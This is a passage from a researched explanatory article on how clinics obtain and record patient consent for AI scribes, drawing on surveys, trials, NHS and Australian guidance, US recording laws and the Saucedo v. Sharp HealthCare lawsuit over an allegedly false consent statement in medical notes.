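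Other survey answers are better evidence that the brief request left out things that mattered to patients. At least 96% of patients rated how the audio was used, where it went and who had access to it as important or very important to their decision. Sixty-one of the 103 did not want their data shared with the scribe's vendor. Since 84 agreed to the brief wording, at least 42 of them, or half, must have agreed to the scribe while objecting to vendor sharing. Some would have accepted the scribe anyway, because at least 15 people with the same objection agreed even to the fuller wording. But patients can weigh vendor sharing against the benefits only if someone tells them about it.

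The doctor often can't supply the missing facts. Many of the NYU clinicians were unsure how the data was stored or secured. *For the record* cites a survey of general practitioners (GPs) in which only 66% had read the terms and conditions of the tools they used. The other third, like the website visitors in McDonald and Cranor's study, accepted terms they hadn't read, but these terms also affected their patients.

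Doctors may also use the software for more than patients have agreed to, since agreeing to "help with my notes" does not cover help with diagnosis or treatment. In the NYU survey, 63.1% were comfortable with a scribe writing routine notes, 42.7% with AI supporting treatment plans and 30.1% with AI supporting diagnosis. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, asked British GPs how they used their scribes. Of the 216 current users who described their use, 20 reported tasks such as interpreting symptoms, suggesting diagnoses or checking treatment plans.

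### The time it takes to ask and the time the scribe saves

A fuller explanation can take up a large part of the visit. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family physicians around Toronto in late 2024. They watched five with patients, had the other twelve demonstrate their routine, and interviewed all 17. Fifteen described introducing the scribe and obtaining consent as a demand on the visit.

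One physician at a rural walk-in clinic estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit, or 13% to 50% of the time. This is one doctor's estimate, and a doctor who sees the same patients for years would not have to explain the software from scratch each time. Another physician recalled patients who kept asking questions after they had agreed.

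A doctor could instead ask, "I use software that records our conversation and drafts my notes. Is that all right?" This takes six seconds at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, but it leaves out all three facts that nearly every NYU patient considered important.

The time a scribe saves on each visit is closer to the length of the short request than the long one. The American Medical Association's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (2025) reports an estimate by Kaiser Permanente's Northern California medical group that scribes saved its doctors 15,791 hours of documentation. Kaiser Permanente reports 2,576,627 visits, so the estimated saving is about 22 seconds per visit, long enough to say about 55 words. At that rate, a doctor would need six visits with the same patient to make up the time spent on a two-minute explanation.

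Other estimates of the time saved on notes range from about 12 seconds to about two minutes a visit, and the largest comes from a study without a comparison group. Duggan and colleagues found that time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment when 46 clinicians, some nominated by their departments, started using a scribe. But note-writing can get faster for other reasons. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit and non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7, so the scribe users' time fell by about 12 seconds more.

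*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the group without a scribe, and the other had no clear effect. A larger, non-randomised study followed 8,581 clinicians at five health systems. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients, according to Medical Economics, or 10% less time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. For a doctor who sees a patient every 15 to 30 minutes, that is 30 seconds to a minute less per visit.

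Doctors have better reasons than speed for wanting a scribe. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues timed 169 consultations. With a scribe, doctors looked at the patient for 77% of the visit, compared with 70% without one, but visits were no shorter. The Pennsylvania clinicians felt much less distracted by documentation while talking with patients. Burnout scores improved with both scribes in the UCLA trial, although the researchers say this needs confirming. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that his colleagues did not save the five or ten minutes a visit they had expected, yet about 70% of the physicians there use a scribe.

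Patients also benefit from a more attentive doctor, so asking to use a scribe is often reasonable. But the doctor benefits even if the patient understands little, and explaining the scribe takes time from an already short visit. One NYU physician called consent plus an explanation "a waste of time" when every second counts. A doctor under that pressure will tend to use the six-second version.

### Why so few patients refuse

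Fewer than 0.5% of Kaiser Permanente's patients refused the scribe where clinics followed standard notification procedures, such as signs or a spoken explanation, according to a paper by Kaiser's own researchers that Lawrence and colleagues cite. One Kaiser account says only that patients "are informed" that the scribe is in use, while another says that clinicians seek the patient's approval before recording. AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes a one-page handout, posters in the clinics and consent before use. The refusal rate is more informative if doctors asked patients directly than if clinics only put up posters.

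Refusals are also rare elsewhere. Medical Economics reports that fewer than 10% of patients in the UCLA trial declined. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a small palliative care pilot in which two trainee doctors obtained consent in all 21 cases.

Patients express much more reluctance in surveys. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits in which the doctor had used an AI scribe. Clinicians had to tell everyone in the room about the recording, and patients could decline it. For a future visit with the same doctor, 73.6% wanted the scribe again and 18.9% did not.

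Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, surveyed patients at the University of California, Davis, before an AI scribe was introduced there. Of 1,893 respondents, 48% expected it to improve their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Only six said they understood ambient AI very well. About 48% said they were likely to opt in and 24% said they were unlikely to.

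| Source | Measure | Share against the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* | Refused in the visit | 0 of 21 cases |
| Kaiser's researchers, cited by Lawrence and colleagues | Refused | Under 0.5% |
| UCLA trial, reported by Medical Economics | Refused | Under 10% |
| Kaiser Permanente | Felt some discomfort, surveyed after a visit with the scribe | 8% |
| Lawrence and colleagues | Did not agree to the brief wording | 18.4% |
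| Shah and colleagues | Would not want it again | 18.9% |
| Leiserowitz and colleagues | Expected it to make visits worse | 19% |
| Kathiramalai and colleagues | Unlikely to opt in | 24.1% |
| Lawrence and colleagues | Did not agree to the fuller wording | 44.7% |

Nearly 60% of the Stanford respondents were 70 or older, and the researchers don't know how many people ignored the survey. The Davis respondents were older, whiter and more often female than the clinics' patients as a whole. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because people aged 18 to 30 were the most sceptical at Davis, while those over 60 were the most likely to want no AI at all at the fracture clinic.

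Many patients who agree in the consulting room probably mean it. In all three surveys, supporters outnumber opponents by at least two to one. Some patients told Lawrence and colleagues that they agreed because they trusted their doctor, and one assumed that the hospital's lawyers and privacy specialists had vetted the technology. Relying on someone who knows more is a sensible way to decide in a hurry. But at the fracture clinic, fewer patients trusted the health system to protect their data (48%) than trusted their doctor to use ambient AI appropriately (56%).

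Real acceptance cannot explain a refusal rate below 0.5%, though. In Kaiser's own survey of 118 patients whose doctors had used the scribe during their visits, 8% had some discomfort with it, at least sixteen times the refusal rate. That is only about nine people, but in the larger Stanford survey, about a fifth of patients whose doctor had just used a scribe would rather not have one next time. The survey did not record their reasons. Some may have agreed willingly and then found that it didn't help, and others may have wanted to refuse on the day.

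This gap could arise because the explanation is incomplete, since patients who do not know where a recording goes have less reason to object. Patients may also feel social pressure to agree, even if the explanation were perfect. One NYU physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Another said the imbalance of power made it hard to obtain proper consent in the moment, and a patient suggested that front-desk staff should ask, so that nobody felt pressed into saying yes. At the fracture clinic, about a third of patients said they would be more likely to agree if their clinician recommended the scribe, about half said it would make no difference, and six people said they would be less likely to agree. The questionnaire could not show whether a recommendation swayed patients because they trusted the doctor's judgement or because they did not want to disappoint the doctor.

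If patients knew where the recording went and could refuse without facing their doctor, the share who refused would probably be closer to one in five than to one in two hundred. None of these studies tested this by randomly varying the explanation or the person who asks. Youden's index can't be calculated here because nobody knows which patients should have refused. The fuller NYU wording may also have put off some people who would have liked the scribe, much as the French cookie button that mentioned tracking may have put off some users.

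### Patients whom doctors do not ask

Refusal rates leave out patients who never got the chance to refuse. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed British GPs in August 2025. Of the 141 who used a scribe, only 63% routinely asked for consent. Among those who did ask, 89% said that no more than a tenth of patients declined. One GP who did not ask wrote that the scribe was "just a scribing tool", no different from a Dictaphone. That comparison is poor, because a doctor dictating a letter records only the doctor's voice. Another GP relied on notices around the practice and on the consulting room doors and desks.

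Other doctors choose whom to ask. NYU clinicians described using a "gut feeling" to pick out "the patients who won't like it". In Toronto, some physicians did not mention the scribe in visits they expected to be stressful. One said that in very sensitive appointments with a patient who was new to the scribe, "I usually just don't bring it up". These physicians left the scribe off and wrote the notes themselves, rather than recording patients in secret.

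Selective asking can make the refusal rate much lower than the share of patients who don't want a scribe. Suppose 20 of a doctor's 100 patients would prefer not to have one, and the doctor correctly guesses who 15 of them are and doesn't ask them. Of the 85 patients asked, five are reluctant. If two of those five say so, the refusal rate is 2.4%, although 20% of the doctor's patients did not want the scribe.

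Hospitals often do not record why a scribe stayed off, so they can't tell how often patients declined or doctors did not ask. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot in which clinicians used the scribe in 66.7% of 8,100 visits, with individual rates ranging from 30% to 89%. Neither the hospital nor the vendor recorded why it went unused in the rest. At Vanderbilt, where scribes wrote about a fifth of visit notes, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* lists several reasons for not using them, including long-winded drafts, errors, and patients' or clinicians' concerns about recording. Noting in each record whether the patient declined, the doctor did not ask or the software was unsuitable would take a few seconds and make refusal rates far more informative.

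There is a decent case for not asking a distressed patient about the scribe. Someone who has come in about a miscarriage or suicidal thoughts shouldn't have to think about data storage first. But the doctor is then guessing what the patient would choose, and may guess wrong. The Toronto physicians found the scribe especially valuable with mental health patients, who felt that the doctor was paying them more attention. So the scribe may help most in some of the visits where doctors are most reluctant to bring it up.

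If doctors ask only some patients about using a scribe, some groups may also get worse notes than others. When a patient with a heavy accent asked one NYU physician whether the scribe would understand him, the physician did not know and went without it. Derksen and colleagues warn that if doctors mainly use scribes with fluent, health-literate English speakers, patients who already find it harder to get good care will miss out.

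### Agreeing and then holding back

Patients who agree to a scribe can still protect themselves by not telling the doctor everything. In the NYU survey, 63.1% said a scribe would not change how they behaved in a routine physical examination. But 35% said they would censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% sexual health and 51.5% illegal activity. Nearly 78% wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient feared that someone could use women's health information against them in the current political climate.

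These are predictions, and people do not always act as they predict. At the fracture clinic, where the question did not name a topic, 30% expected to be less open and 44% did not. The Toronto physicians suspected that some patients held back, but they could not observe what patients left out. The University of Edinburgh review covered by Medical Economics includes the same concern about substance use, domestic violence and mental health, but its risk analysis relies largely on editorials and opinion pieces.

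If even a small part of the effect on what patients disclose is real, it matters more than the refusal rate. Patients who refuse the scribe lose a better note and some eye contact, but someone who agrees and then doesn't mention their drinking may get the wrong prescription, even though the hospital counts their consent as a success.

Patients agree to the recording at the start of the visit, before they or the doctor know where the conversation will go. Someone who comes about a sore knee and says yes may, ten minutes later, want to explain that their partner pushed them down the stairs. They must then interrupt the most difficult part of the visit to ask the doctor to stop the recording, keep quiet, or say it and hope the recording does no harm.

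Two Toronto physicians described patients who agreed to the scribe, or knew it was running, and then asked during the visit to have it turned off. One was already in a vulnerable state and did not want another thing to think about. The other did not want a sensitive matter recorded, even though the physician promised to delete it. The physician thought he objected to anyone else forming an opinion or writing a note about him. If so, a longer explanation of data security would not have helped.

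Switching off a scribe does not necessarily erase what it has recorded. Depending on the product, a transcript or audio file may already exist, and Huang and colleagues point out that someone could request it in a complaint, a malpractice case or a legal inquiry. Some patients have sued over recordings they allege they never agreed to. The recording can also include details about people who had no say in it. One Toronto physician found that a man's remark about his wife's sore leg had gone into the man's own note. Another physician's patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe's draft listed it as the main diagnosis.

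Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept a scribe for some kinds of visit, such as routine check-ups, and decline it for others, such as mental health assessments. That would help when the subject is known in advance, and clinics could settle the choice before the patient arrives, as many of the NYU participants wanted. For subjects that come up without warning, Huang and colleagues propose a visible pause control and a clear sign that recording is under way. A doctor can also offer to stop recording when the conversation turns to sex, drugs or violence, so the patient does not have to ask.

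## Consent in stages: before, during and after the visit

To fix rushed consent to AI scribes, researchers mainly propose spreading the request over several moments. The patient gets the explanation before the appointment, the doctor asks for a short confirmation in the room, and the patient can stop the recording or withdraw later. Lawrence and colleagues based this design on what patients and clinicians told them but did not test it, and no published trial seems to have tried it with a scribe. The nearest evidence comes from surgery and medical research, where hospitals have been moving consent information out of the consultation for years.

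### What each person does

| Stage | Who acts | Doctor's time | What the patient can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | The clinic sends an explanation; the patient reads it and answers | None | Everything, because no recording exists |
| Start of the visit | The doctor confirms with everyone in the room | About 10 seconds | Whether the recording starts |
| During the visit | The patient or doctor asks for a pause | A few seconds | What the software records from then on |
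| After the visit | The doctor checks and signs the note; the clinic handles any withdrawal | No more than the usual review | Future visits, and sometimes how long the clinic keeps the audio |

The explanation can go out with the appointment reminder through a patient portal, the website or app where patients see their records and messages. The message has room for the facts about the audio that nearly every NYU patient wanted. Patients could answer "yes", "no" or "ask me at the visit". Those who do not use the portal could get a leaflet or a conversation at the front desk.

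In the room, the doctor might say, "You had our message about the recording software. Are you still happy for me to use it today? I can switch it off at any point." That takes about ten seconds. The doctor also has to ask any relative who came along, who won't have received the message.

### What trials of earlier consent found

Moving the explanation out of the consultation can save doctors a lot of time. At a German university hospital, Leicht, Schuetze and colleagues timed consent talks with 153 patients about to have their gallbladder or part of their colon removed (*Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery*, 2026). Some patients watched a video first, then asked the doctor their remaining questions. The median talk took 1.5 minutes with the video and 8.1 without it for gallbladder surgery, and 3.3 minutes versus 11.9 for colon surgery. One Toronto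 physician needed two to five minutes to explain an AI scribe, and the same proportional cut would reduce that to about 20 to 85 seconds.

The hospital alternated between the two methods by period instead of assigning patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though probably not by enough to explain so large a gap. The measured time also excluded the time patients spent watching and the time doctors spent choosing segments for each patient's video. A clinic could send every patient the same explanation of a scribe, so doctors would spend almost no time choosing segments.

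Consent methods that save the doctor time usually take more of the patient's. Cohen, Byrom and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, reviewed 35 studies of electronic consent, mostly for medical research. Ten compared how long electronic and paper consent took. Electronic consent was slower in seven, faster in two and about the same in one. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* describes a trial of 200 adults in which video added 5.6 minutes to the consent process for a biobank, a store of tissue samples for research. Extra minutes matter less at home the evening before a visit than during a 15-minute appointment.

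Electronic consent also tends to improve understanding, or at least not to harm it. In the review by Cohen and colleagues, 20 studies compared understanding between electronic and paper consent, and none found an overall advantage for paper. Ten of these used established questionnaires, and six of those ten found that people understood at least some points better with electronic consent. Two of the reviewers work for the drug company AstraZeneca and one for Signant Health, which sells software for clinical trials, so they had some interest in a good result for electronic consent. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, another review, also found that most studies reported better understanding, but it found mixed evidence on whether people remember the information over time.

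*An informational video for informed consent improves patient comprehension* reports the trial closest to a portal message. One group of hip replacement patients was emailed a link to an 18-minute video one to three days before admission, in addition to the usual form and talk. These patients understood more than those who were not sent the video. The doctors who held the talks did not know who had received it.

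The saving in doctors' time probably carries over to consent for scribes, but the gain in understanding is less certain. Consent forms for large cancer trials average 21 pages, so almost any clearer format would improve on them. The important facts about a scribe fit on one screen, so patients would mainly gain from hearing facts that doctors now leave out. Patients also have less reason to pay attention, since someone facing a hip replacement has good reason to watch an 18-minute video, but someone with a sore throat may ignore even a short recording notice.

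The trials provide little evidence about refusal. In five studies that Cohen and colleagues compared, electronic consent raised the share of people who agreed in two, made little difference in one, and lowered it in one when people used an app but not when they watched a video. In the fifth, more people enrolled after a face-to-face conversation than after electronic consent, although similar shares of both groups had said immediately afterwards that they intended to. Having someone in the room may have helped people finish enrolling, or people may have found it harder to back out of a promise made in person. If the second explanation is right, no longer having the doctor ask about the scribe would increase refusals, as it should if some patients now agree out of politeness.

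*Electronic informed consent* (Mazzochi, Dennis and Chun, 2023) also found mixed effects on enrolment, in five studies with a high risk of bias. Enrolment would be a poor guide to consent for scribes even in better studies, because researchers hope that people will join, whereas a good request for a scribe lets reluctant patients say no. Also, no trial recorded which people should have refused.

### Messages that patients do not read

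One NYU physician objected that when a form comes before the appointment, "people sometimes just agree without reading". A Polish trial supports this worry and offers a partial solution. *Impact of video-based incentive on patient willingness to read the informed consent* (Kisielewska, Kościołek and colleagues, 2025) reports on 102 patients awaiting keyhole surgery. Only 34% of the control group said they had read the whole consent form, compared with 84% of patients who first watched a video of under two minutes on why the form mattered. Some who watched the video may have exaggerated, because they had just heard that they ought to read the form. They also watched it in a quiet room at the hospital, which a clinic cannot provide when it sends a message to someone's phone.

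The most common reason for not reading was length, followed by the belief that the doctor had already explained everything. That belief is especially dangerous when consent comes in stages. A patient may skip the message expecting the doctor to explain, while the doctor skips the explanation because the patient was sent the message. The patient could then go through every stage without learning about the AI.

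In the control group, 11 of the 15 patients who had never had surgery read the whole form, compared with 7 of the 38 who had. Among patients shown the video, 33 of the 40 who had had surgery read it. The difference in the control group looks like habituation, although the two sets of patients may have differed in other ways. A clinic that sends a scribe notice before every appointment should therefore expect its regular patients to be the first to ignore it.

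How much time the doctor saves depends heavily on how many patients read the message. Suppose a full explanation takes two minutes and a confirmation takes ten seconds. If 34 of 100 patients have read the message and the doctor explains the scribe to the other 66, the average is about 83 seconds per patient, compared with 120 without a message. If 84 have read it, the average falls to about 28 seconds.

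This calculation assumes the doctor can tell who has read the message, but a "yes" in the portal does not show that. *Implementation of Electronic Informed Consent in Biomedical Research and Stakeholders’ Perspectives* reports that some electronic consent systems include a short quiz before the signature, though research participants warned against making it feel like a test. For a scribe, one question about who keeps the recording would be enough to show the doctor which patients need the longer explanation.

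### When silence counts as yes

Under an opt-in rule, the clinic leaves the scribe off until the patient agrees, and under an opt-out rule it uses the scribe unless the patient objects. When patients have not read the message, a clinic with an opt-out rule records people who would have refused, while one with an opt-in rule leaves the scribe off for people who would have welcomed it. A clinic can avoid both errors by asking in the room when a patient has not answered the message. Lawrence and colleagues recommend opt-in.

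Official guidance is divided, and England's position is close to opt-out. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says doctors need not ask for explicit consent when a scribe supports the patient's own care. They can rely on implied consent, the legal idea that someone who seeks treatment accepts the ordinary use of their information in providing it. They must still tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session, because scribes are so new that patients may not know about them, and they must respect a refusal. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) identified transparency without explicit consent as a key message.

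NHS England offers example wording of about 120 words, which takes about 50 seconds to say. It covers the recording, the doctor's review, the uses of the notes and the deletion of the audio. It omits the patient's option to refuse and the name of the company that supplies the software. Elsewhere, the guidance requires organisations to tell people about their right to object, but allows them to do so in written materials. A clinic could therefore put that right on a poster while the doctor announces, "I will be using an ambient scribe".

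Asking "Is that all right?" adds about a second, so saving time doesn't justify leaving it out. A better argument for leaving it out is that doctors don't ask permission before typing notes, but typing doesn't record the patient's voice. A hurried patient who hears an announcement is also unlikely to interrupt it.

When a patient objects to the use of AI, NHS England tells clinicians to explain how this might affect care, for example by leaving less time for conversation or producing less structured notes. Patients should know this, but in the consulting room it can sound like a penalty for refusing. They would feel less pressure if they read it at home before the visit.

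Practice in England is sometimes stricter than the guidance. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 pilot in two Midlands counties, where clinicians typically greeted the patient, asked for explicit consent and only then started recording. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a companion document for organisations that adopt scribes, suggests teaching staff "how to gain permission from patients", which is hard to reconcile with the advice that they need not ask. It also tells organisations to watch for groups of patients who hesitate to seek care because they oppose the technology, and a count of refusals in the consulting room would miss these patients.

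Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health practitioners, takes the opt-in view. Its *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* requires informed consent for scribes that use generative AI, and asks practitioners ideally to note the patient's answer in the record. It adds that the software should require explicit consent before it proceeds, because recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime. Avant, an Australian insurer that covers doctors against legal claims, warns that "I'm using software to assist with your medical record" may fall short of informed consent because it doesn't mention data collection. MIPS, another such insurer, advises doctors to obtain consent before every consultation in which they use a scribe.

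Asking for consent at every visit protects patients whose circumstances have changed, but it also gets patients into the habit of saying yes automatically. NHS England expects that spoken notice at every visit may become unnecessary for patients who already know the technology, although even they may want an AI scribe switched off on a particular day.

### Annual forms, front desks and partial consent

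UC San Diego Health told Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, that it requires written consent once a year and spoken consent from the patient and everyone else in the room at each visit. The yearly form can include details that a doctor has no time to go through, and the spoken check includes companions who never signed the form. But a patient may remember little of the form eleven months later, and the form goes out of date if the hospital changes supplier or storage rules during the year.

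The form also has to be separate from other paperwork. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, told Sisson that patients should give this consent on its own and be able to withdraw it. Lawrence and colleagues likewise advise keeping it separate from general consent to treatment. If a clinic includes the form in a registration pack, most people who sign it will not have read it.

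When a receptionist asks for consent, patients avoid the awkwardness of refusing a doctor, and it takes none of the doctor's time. Some of the NYU clinicians wanted consent settled at registration, but one thought it better to ask when pressing the record button, because otherwise "it feels sneaky somehow". Another expected answers at check-in to depend on patients' health literacy and background. A receptionist may also know no more than the doctor about data storage, so the clinic would need to provide written answers to common questions. Asking at reception works best as a first step, with the doctor still confirming consent in the room.

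Lawrence and colleagues suggest partial consent, which would let patients accept the scribe for only some kinds of visit. Kathiramalai and colleagues also want organisations to seek several specific consents and to ask again over time. But every added choice takes time, and most people in the cookie experiments would not spend four seconds on a settings screen. Adding one answer, "routine visits only", would provide much of the benefit. The scribe would still need a pause button for subjects that come up without warning.

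### Pausing, withdrawing and deleting

A light or an on-screen sign reminds patients that the software is listening after they have forgotten the opening consent question. Lawrence and colleagues cite a review of sensors in health care that recommended such reminders even for people who have already consented. The sign should be simple. Some of the Toronto physicians had scribes that displayed a live transcript. They liked seeing that the software worked, but the moving text distracted them.

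A light shows patients that they are being recorded but gives them no way to stop it. In the English pilot, the controls were on the clinician's computer or phone, and clinicians sometimes paused the recording between patients to ask the next one for consent. A button within reach would let patients stop the recording without asking, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would press it.

Pausing the software does not erase what it has already recorded. Under the English guidance, a refusal made after the scribe has been running also applies only to future use. The patient can separately object to the clinic keeping the data, but the clinic can override that objection if it has compelling grounds. The right to have data erased often does not apply to information used to provide care.

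Deletion can therefore come long after a patient withdraws consent. NHS England says clinics could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need to keep them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A clinic that keeps recordings for monitoring would have to change the example wording, which promises deletion as soon as the doctor has checked the notes.

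A patient's own request can extend the delay. If a patient asks for a copy of their data, the clinic must pause deletion until it has responded. If a patient disputes the note's accuracy and asks the clinic to restrict use of the data, the clinic may not delete anything until it has settled the dispute. These rules preserve evidence that the patient may need, but they will surprise a patient who complained to get the recording deleted.

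Withdrawing consent could at least be as easy as giving it. *Making the most of the waiting room* describes a prototype tablet app for a research registry, in which returning patients could review their consent history and change their answer before seeing the doctor. A version for scribes could also show whether audio from earlier visits still exists and when the clinic will delete it. The clinic could show the deletion date only if its supplier reported it.

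## Records that say consent was given

When a patient agrees aloud to the use of an AI scribe, the only record is usually one sentence in the medical note. A clinic that later has to show that it asked will rely on that sentence, but templates and AI drafts can now insert it whether or not anyone asked.

### From the question to the stored sentence

The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) describes how clinics in California should document consent. Before each recording, the doctor explains the software and asks everyone in the room for consent. Consent can be spoken, but it must be explicit, so a sign on the wall is not enough. The doctor then documents it in the patient's chart. The guide includes an 87-word script, which takes about 35 seconds to say, and a ready-made sentence for the chart stating that the patient "provided verbal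 consent to audio recording".

Doctors can type a sentence saying that the patient consented after hearing the answer, or tick a box that produces it. A template can add the sentence automatically to every note of a certain type, and an AI scribe could include it in its draft. Once the doctor reviews and signs the note, the sentence becomes part of the medical record.

A consent sentence typed by a doctor normally reflects something the patient said, but a template adds the sentence whether or not the patient said anything. The doctor should catch mistakes before signing, but a doctor checking a draft is looking for a wrong dose or a missing symptom. A sentence that has appeared in every note for a year is easy to skip, so habituation affects doctors reviewing notes as well as patients answering the consent question.

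Suppose that a clinic's doctors ask for consent at 63 of every 100 recorded visits, in line with Blease and colleagues' survey of British GPs. If a template adds a sentence saying that consent was given to all 100 notes, the sentence is false in 37 of them, and nothing in the notes shows which. If doctors instead add the sentence by ticking a box, and they tick it at 95% of the visits where they asked and 20% of the visits where they didn't, about 67 notes contain the sentence, and it is true in about 60 of those.

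Youden's index also applies here. It is the share of patients who were asked and whose notes contain the sentence, minus the same share among patients who were not asked. The tick box scores 0.75, and the template scores 0 because its sentence appears in every note.

Automatic sentences also leave refusals unrecorded, because a patient who declines has no recording and no AI draft. The California Telehealth Resource Center suggests a shorter wording, "patient verbally consented/declined". The doctor would delete one word, and the clinic could then count its refusals.

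The audio may not show whether the patient consented. Where the law requires consent before recording, the doctor asks before starting, so a lawful recording can begin after the patient has said yes and sound the same as one made without consent.

### Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

Sharp HealthCare, a large health system in San Diego, adopted a scribe from the Pittsburgh company Abridge in April 2025. Abridge (2025) announced the deal with a quote from a Sharp executive, Brian Lichtenstein, who repeated an old rule of medical record-keeping: "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen." Seven months later, a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp, alleging that its records falsely showed he had given consent.

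Saucedo had a routine physical examination at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in July 2025. He alleges that nobody told him about a recording or asked for his consent. He later found statements in his patient portal notes that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented", according to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*. The lawsuit alleges that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised and acknowledged that it had recorded the visit, as de Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*.

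Saucedo asked Sharp and Abridge to delete the recording. He alleges that Sharp's staff said they could not delete it promptly because the company keeps the data for 30 days after a visit, and that they offered to remove or change the AI-generated note instead. Changing the note would have corrected his medical history but also removed the false statement he was complaining about.

It is unclear what produced the statement. De Marco reports the allegation that Abridge's software inserted it automatically. The complaint also accuses Sharp and its affiliated medical groups of using "boilerplate language", which suggests a template. If a language model wrote the sentence from the audio, it made up an exchange, and the hospital would need to correct the model. If a template added the sentence, the hospital would only need to remove it, but the same false statement could be in thousands of other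 notes.

Sharp told reporters that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation. Abridge did not respond to Sisson. On its support pages, Abridge tells clinicians to follow their own organisation's consent policy and offers a 37-word script that takes about 15 seconds to read. In it, the clinician mentions "a tool that records our conversation" and asks if that is okay, but does not mention AI or an outside company. Even a truthful note that a patient "consented" after hearing the script would therefore cover less than most readers would assume. The privacy policy that Sisson found on Sharp's website was dated April 2003.

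Saucedo may have forgotten being asked for consent. The study of online consent forms found that people remember consent requests badly, although a doctor's direct question is harder to forget than a paragraph in a form. Courts and auditors have good reason to trust a note made at the time over a patient's memory months later, but only if the note's author witnessed the exchange. That reason does not apply to a sentence that software adds to every note.

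The recording probably won't help either side. If Abridge kept to the 30-day schedule, it deleted the audio by the end of August, almost three months before Saucedo sued on November 26. Other patients' notes could be better evidence. If the same sentence about consent appears word for word in the note of every recorded visit, and many of those patients also don't remember being asked, the sentence is weak evidence that any of them consented.

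Saucedo wants damages, corrections to medical records and a court order that would stop Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that plaintiffs have used the threat of such damages to get settlements from hospitals over tracking software on their websites. Many of the scribe cases may also settle before any court decides whether a sentence in a note can prove consent. Saucedo's case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

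### One-party and all-party rules

US federal law follows a one-party rule, under which people may record a conversation they take part in without telling anyone else. Most states have the same rule. A doctor who chooses to use a scribe has therefore given the only consent the law requires. *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025), from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres, describes New York as generally a one-party state. According to the association's July 2026 update, none of the state's AI policies directly addressed ambient scribes.

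Other states have an all-party consent rule, which requires everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records it. *Use of Voice Recordings in the Consultation of Patients* counts fifteen such states, including California. *HIPAA Versus CIPA (California Invasion of Privacy Act)*, relying on a 2017 article, counts eleven. The counts differ partly because some states treat phone calls and face-to-face conversations differently. A clinic that sees patients by video across state lines is safest following the strictest rule that could apply.

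HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not require a patient's consent for an AI scribe as long as the hospital has a suitable data-protection contract with the supplier, according to The HIPAA Journal. Patients have therefore sued under laws on wiretapping and medical confidentiality. A few states have started to write rules for AI. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that Rhode Island requires clinicians to disclose ambient scribes, let patients opt out, and check the draft. Since November 2025, New Mexico has required counsellors and therapists who use AI to address informed consent and opting out, according to *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*.

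Hospitals in one-party consent states sometimes collect consent anyway. *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* describes the use of Abridge at the University of Kansas Medical Center, which treats most of its patients in Kansas and Missouri. Neither state requires patients to consent to audio recording of their visits, but hospital policy requires written consent for all technology used during a visit. The hospital therefore has a signature, which Saucedo's clinic may not have had, but because that signature covers all the technology, it shows very little about whether the patient knew of the scribe.

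In Europe, Article 7 of the GDPR requires an organisation that relies on consent to process personal data to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In California, someone who sues over a secret recording has to prove that they didn't consent, which is hard when a signed note records that they did. A European hospital in Sharp's position would have to explain how the sentence got into the note. But this duty applies only where consent is the legal ground for using the data, and health services often rely on another ground.

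### The later lawsuits

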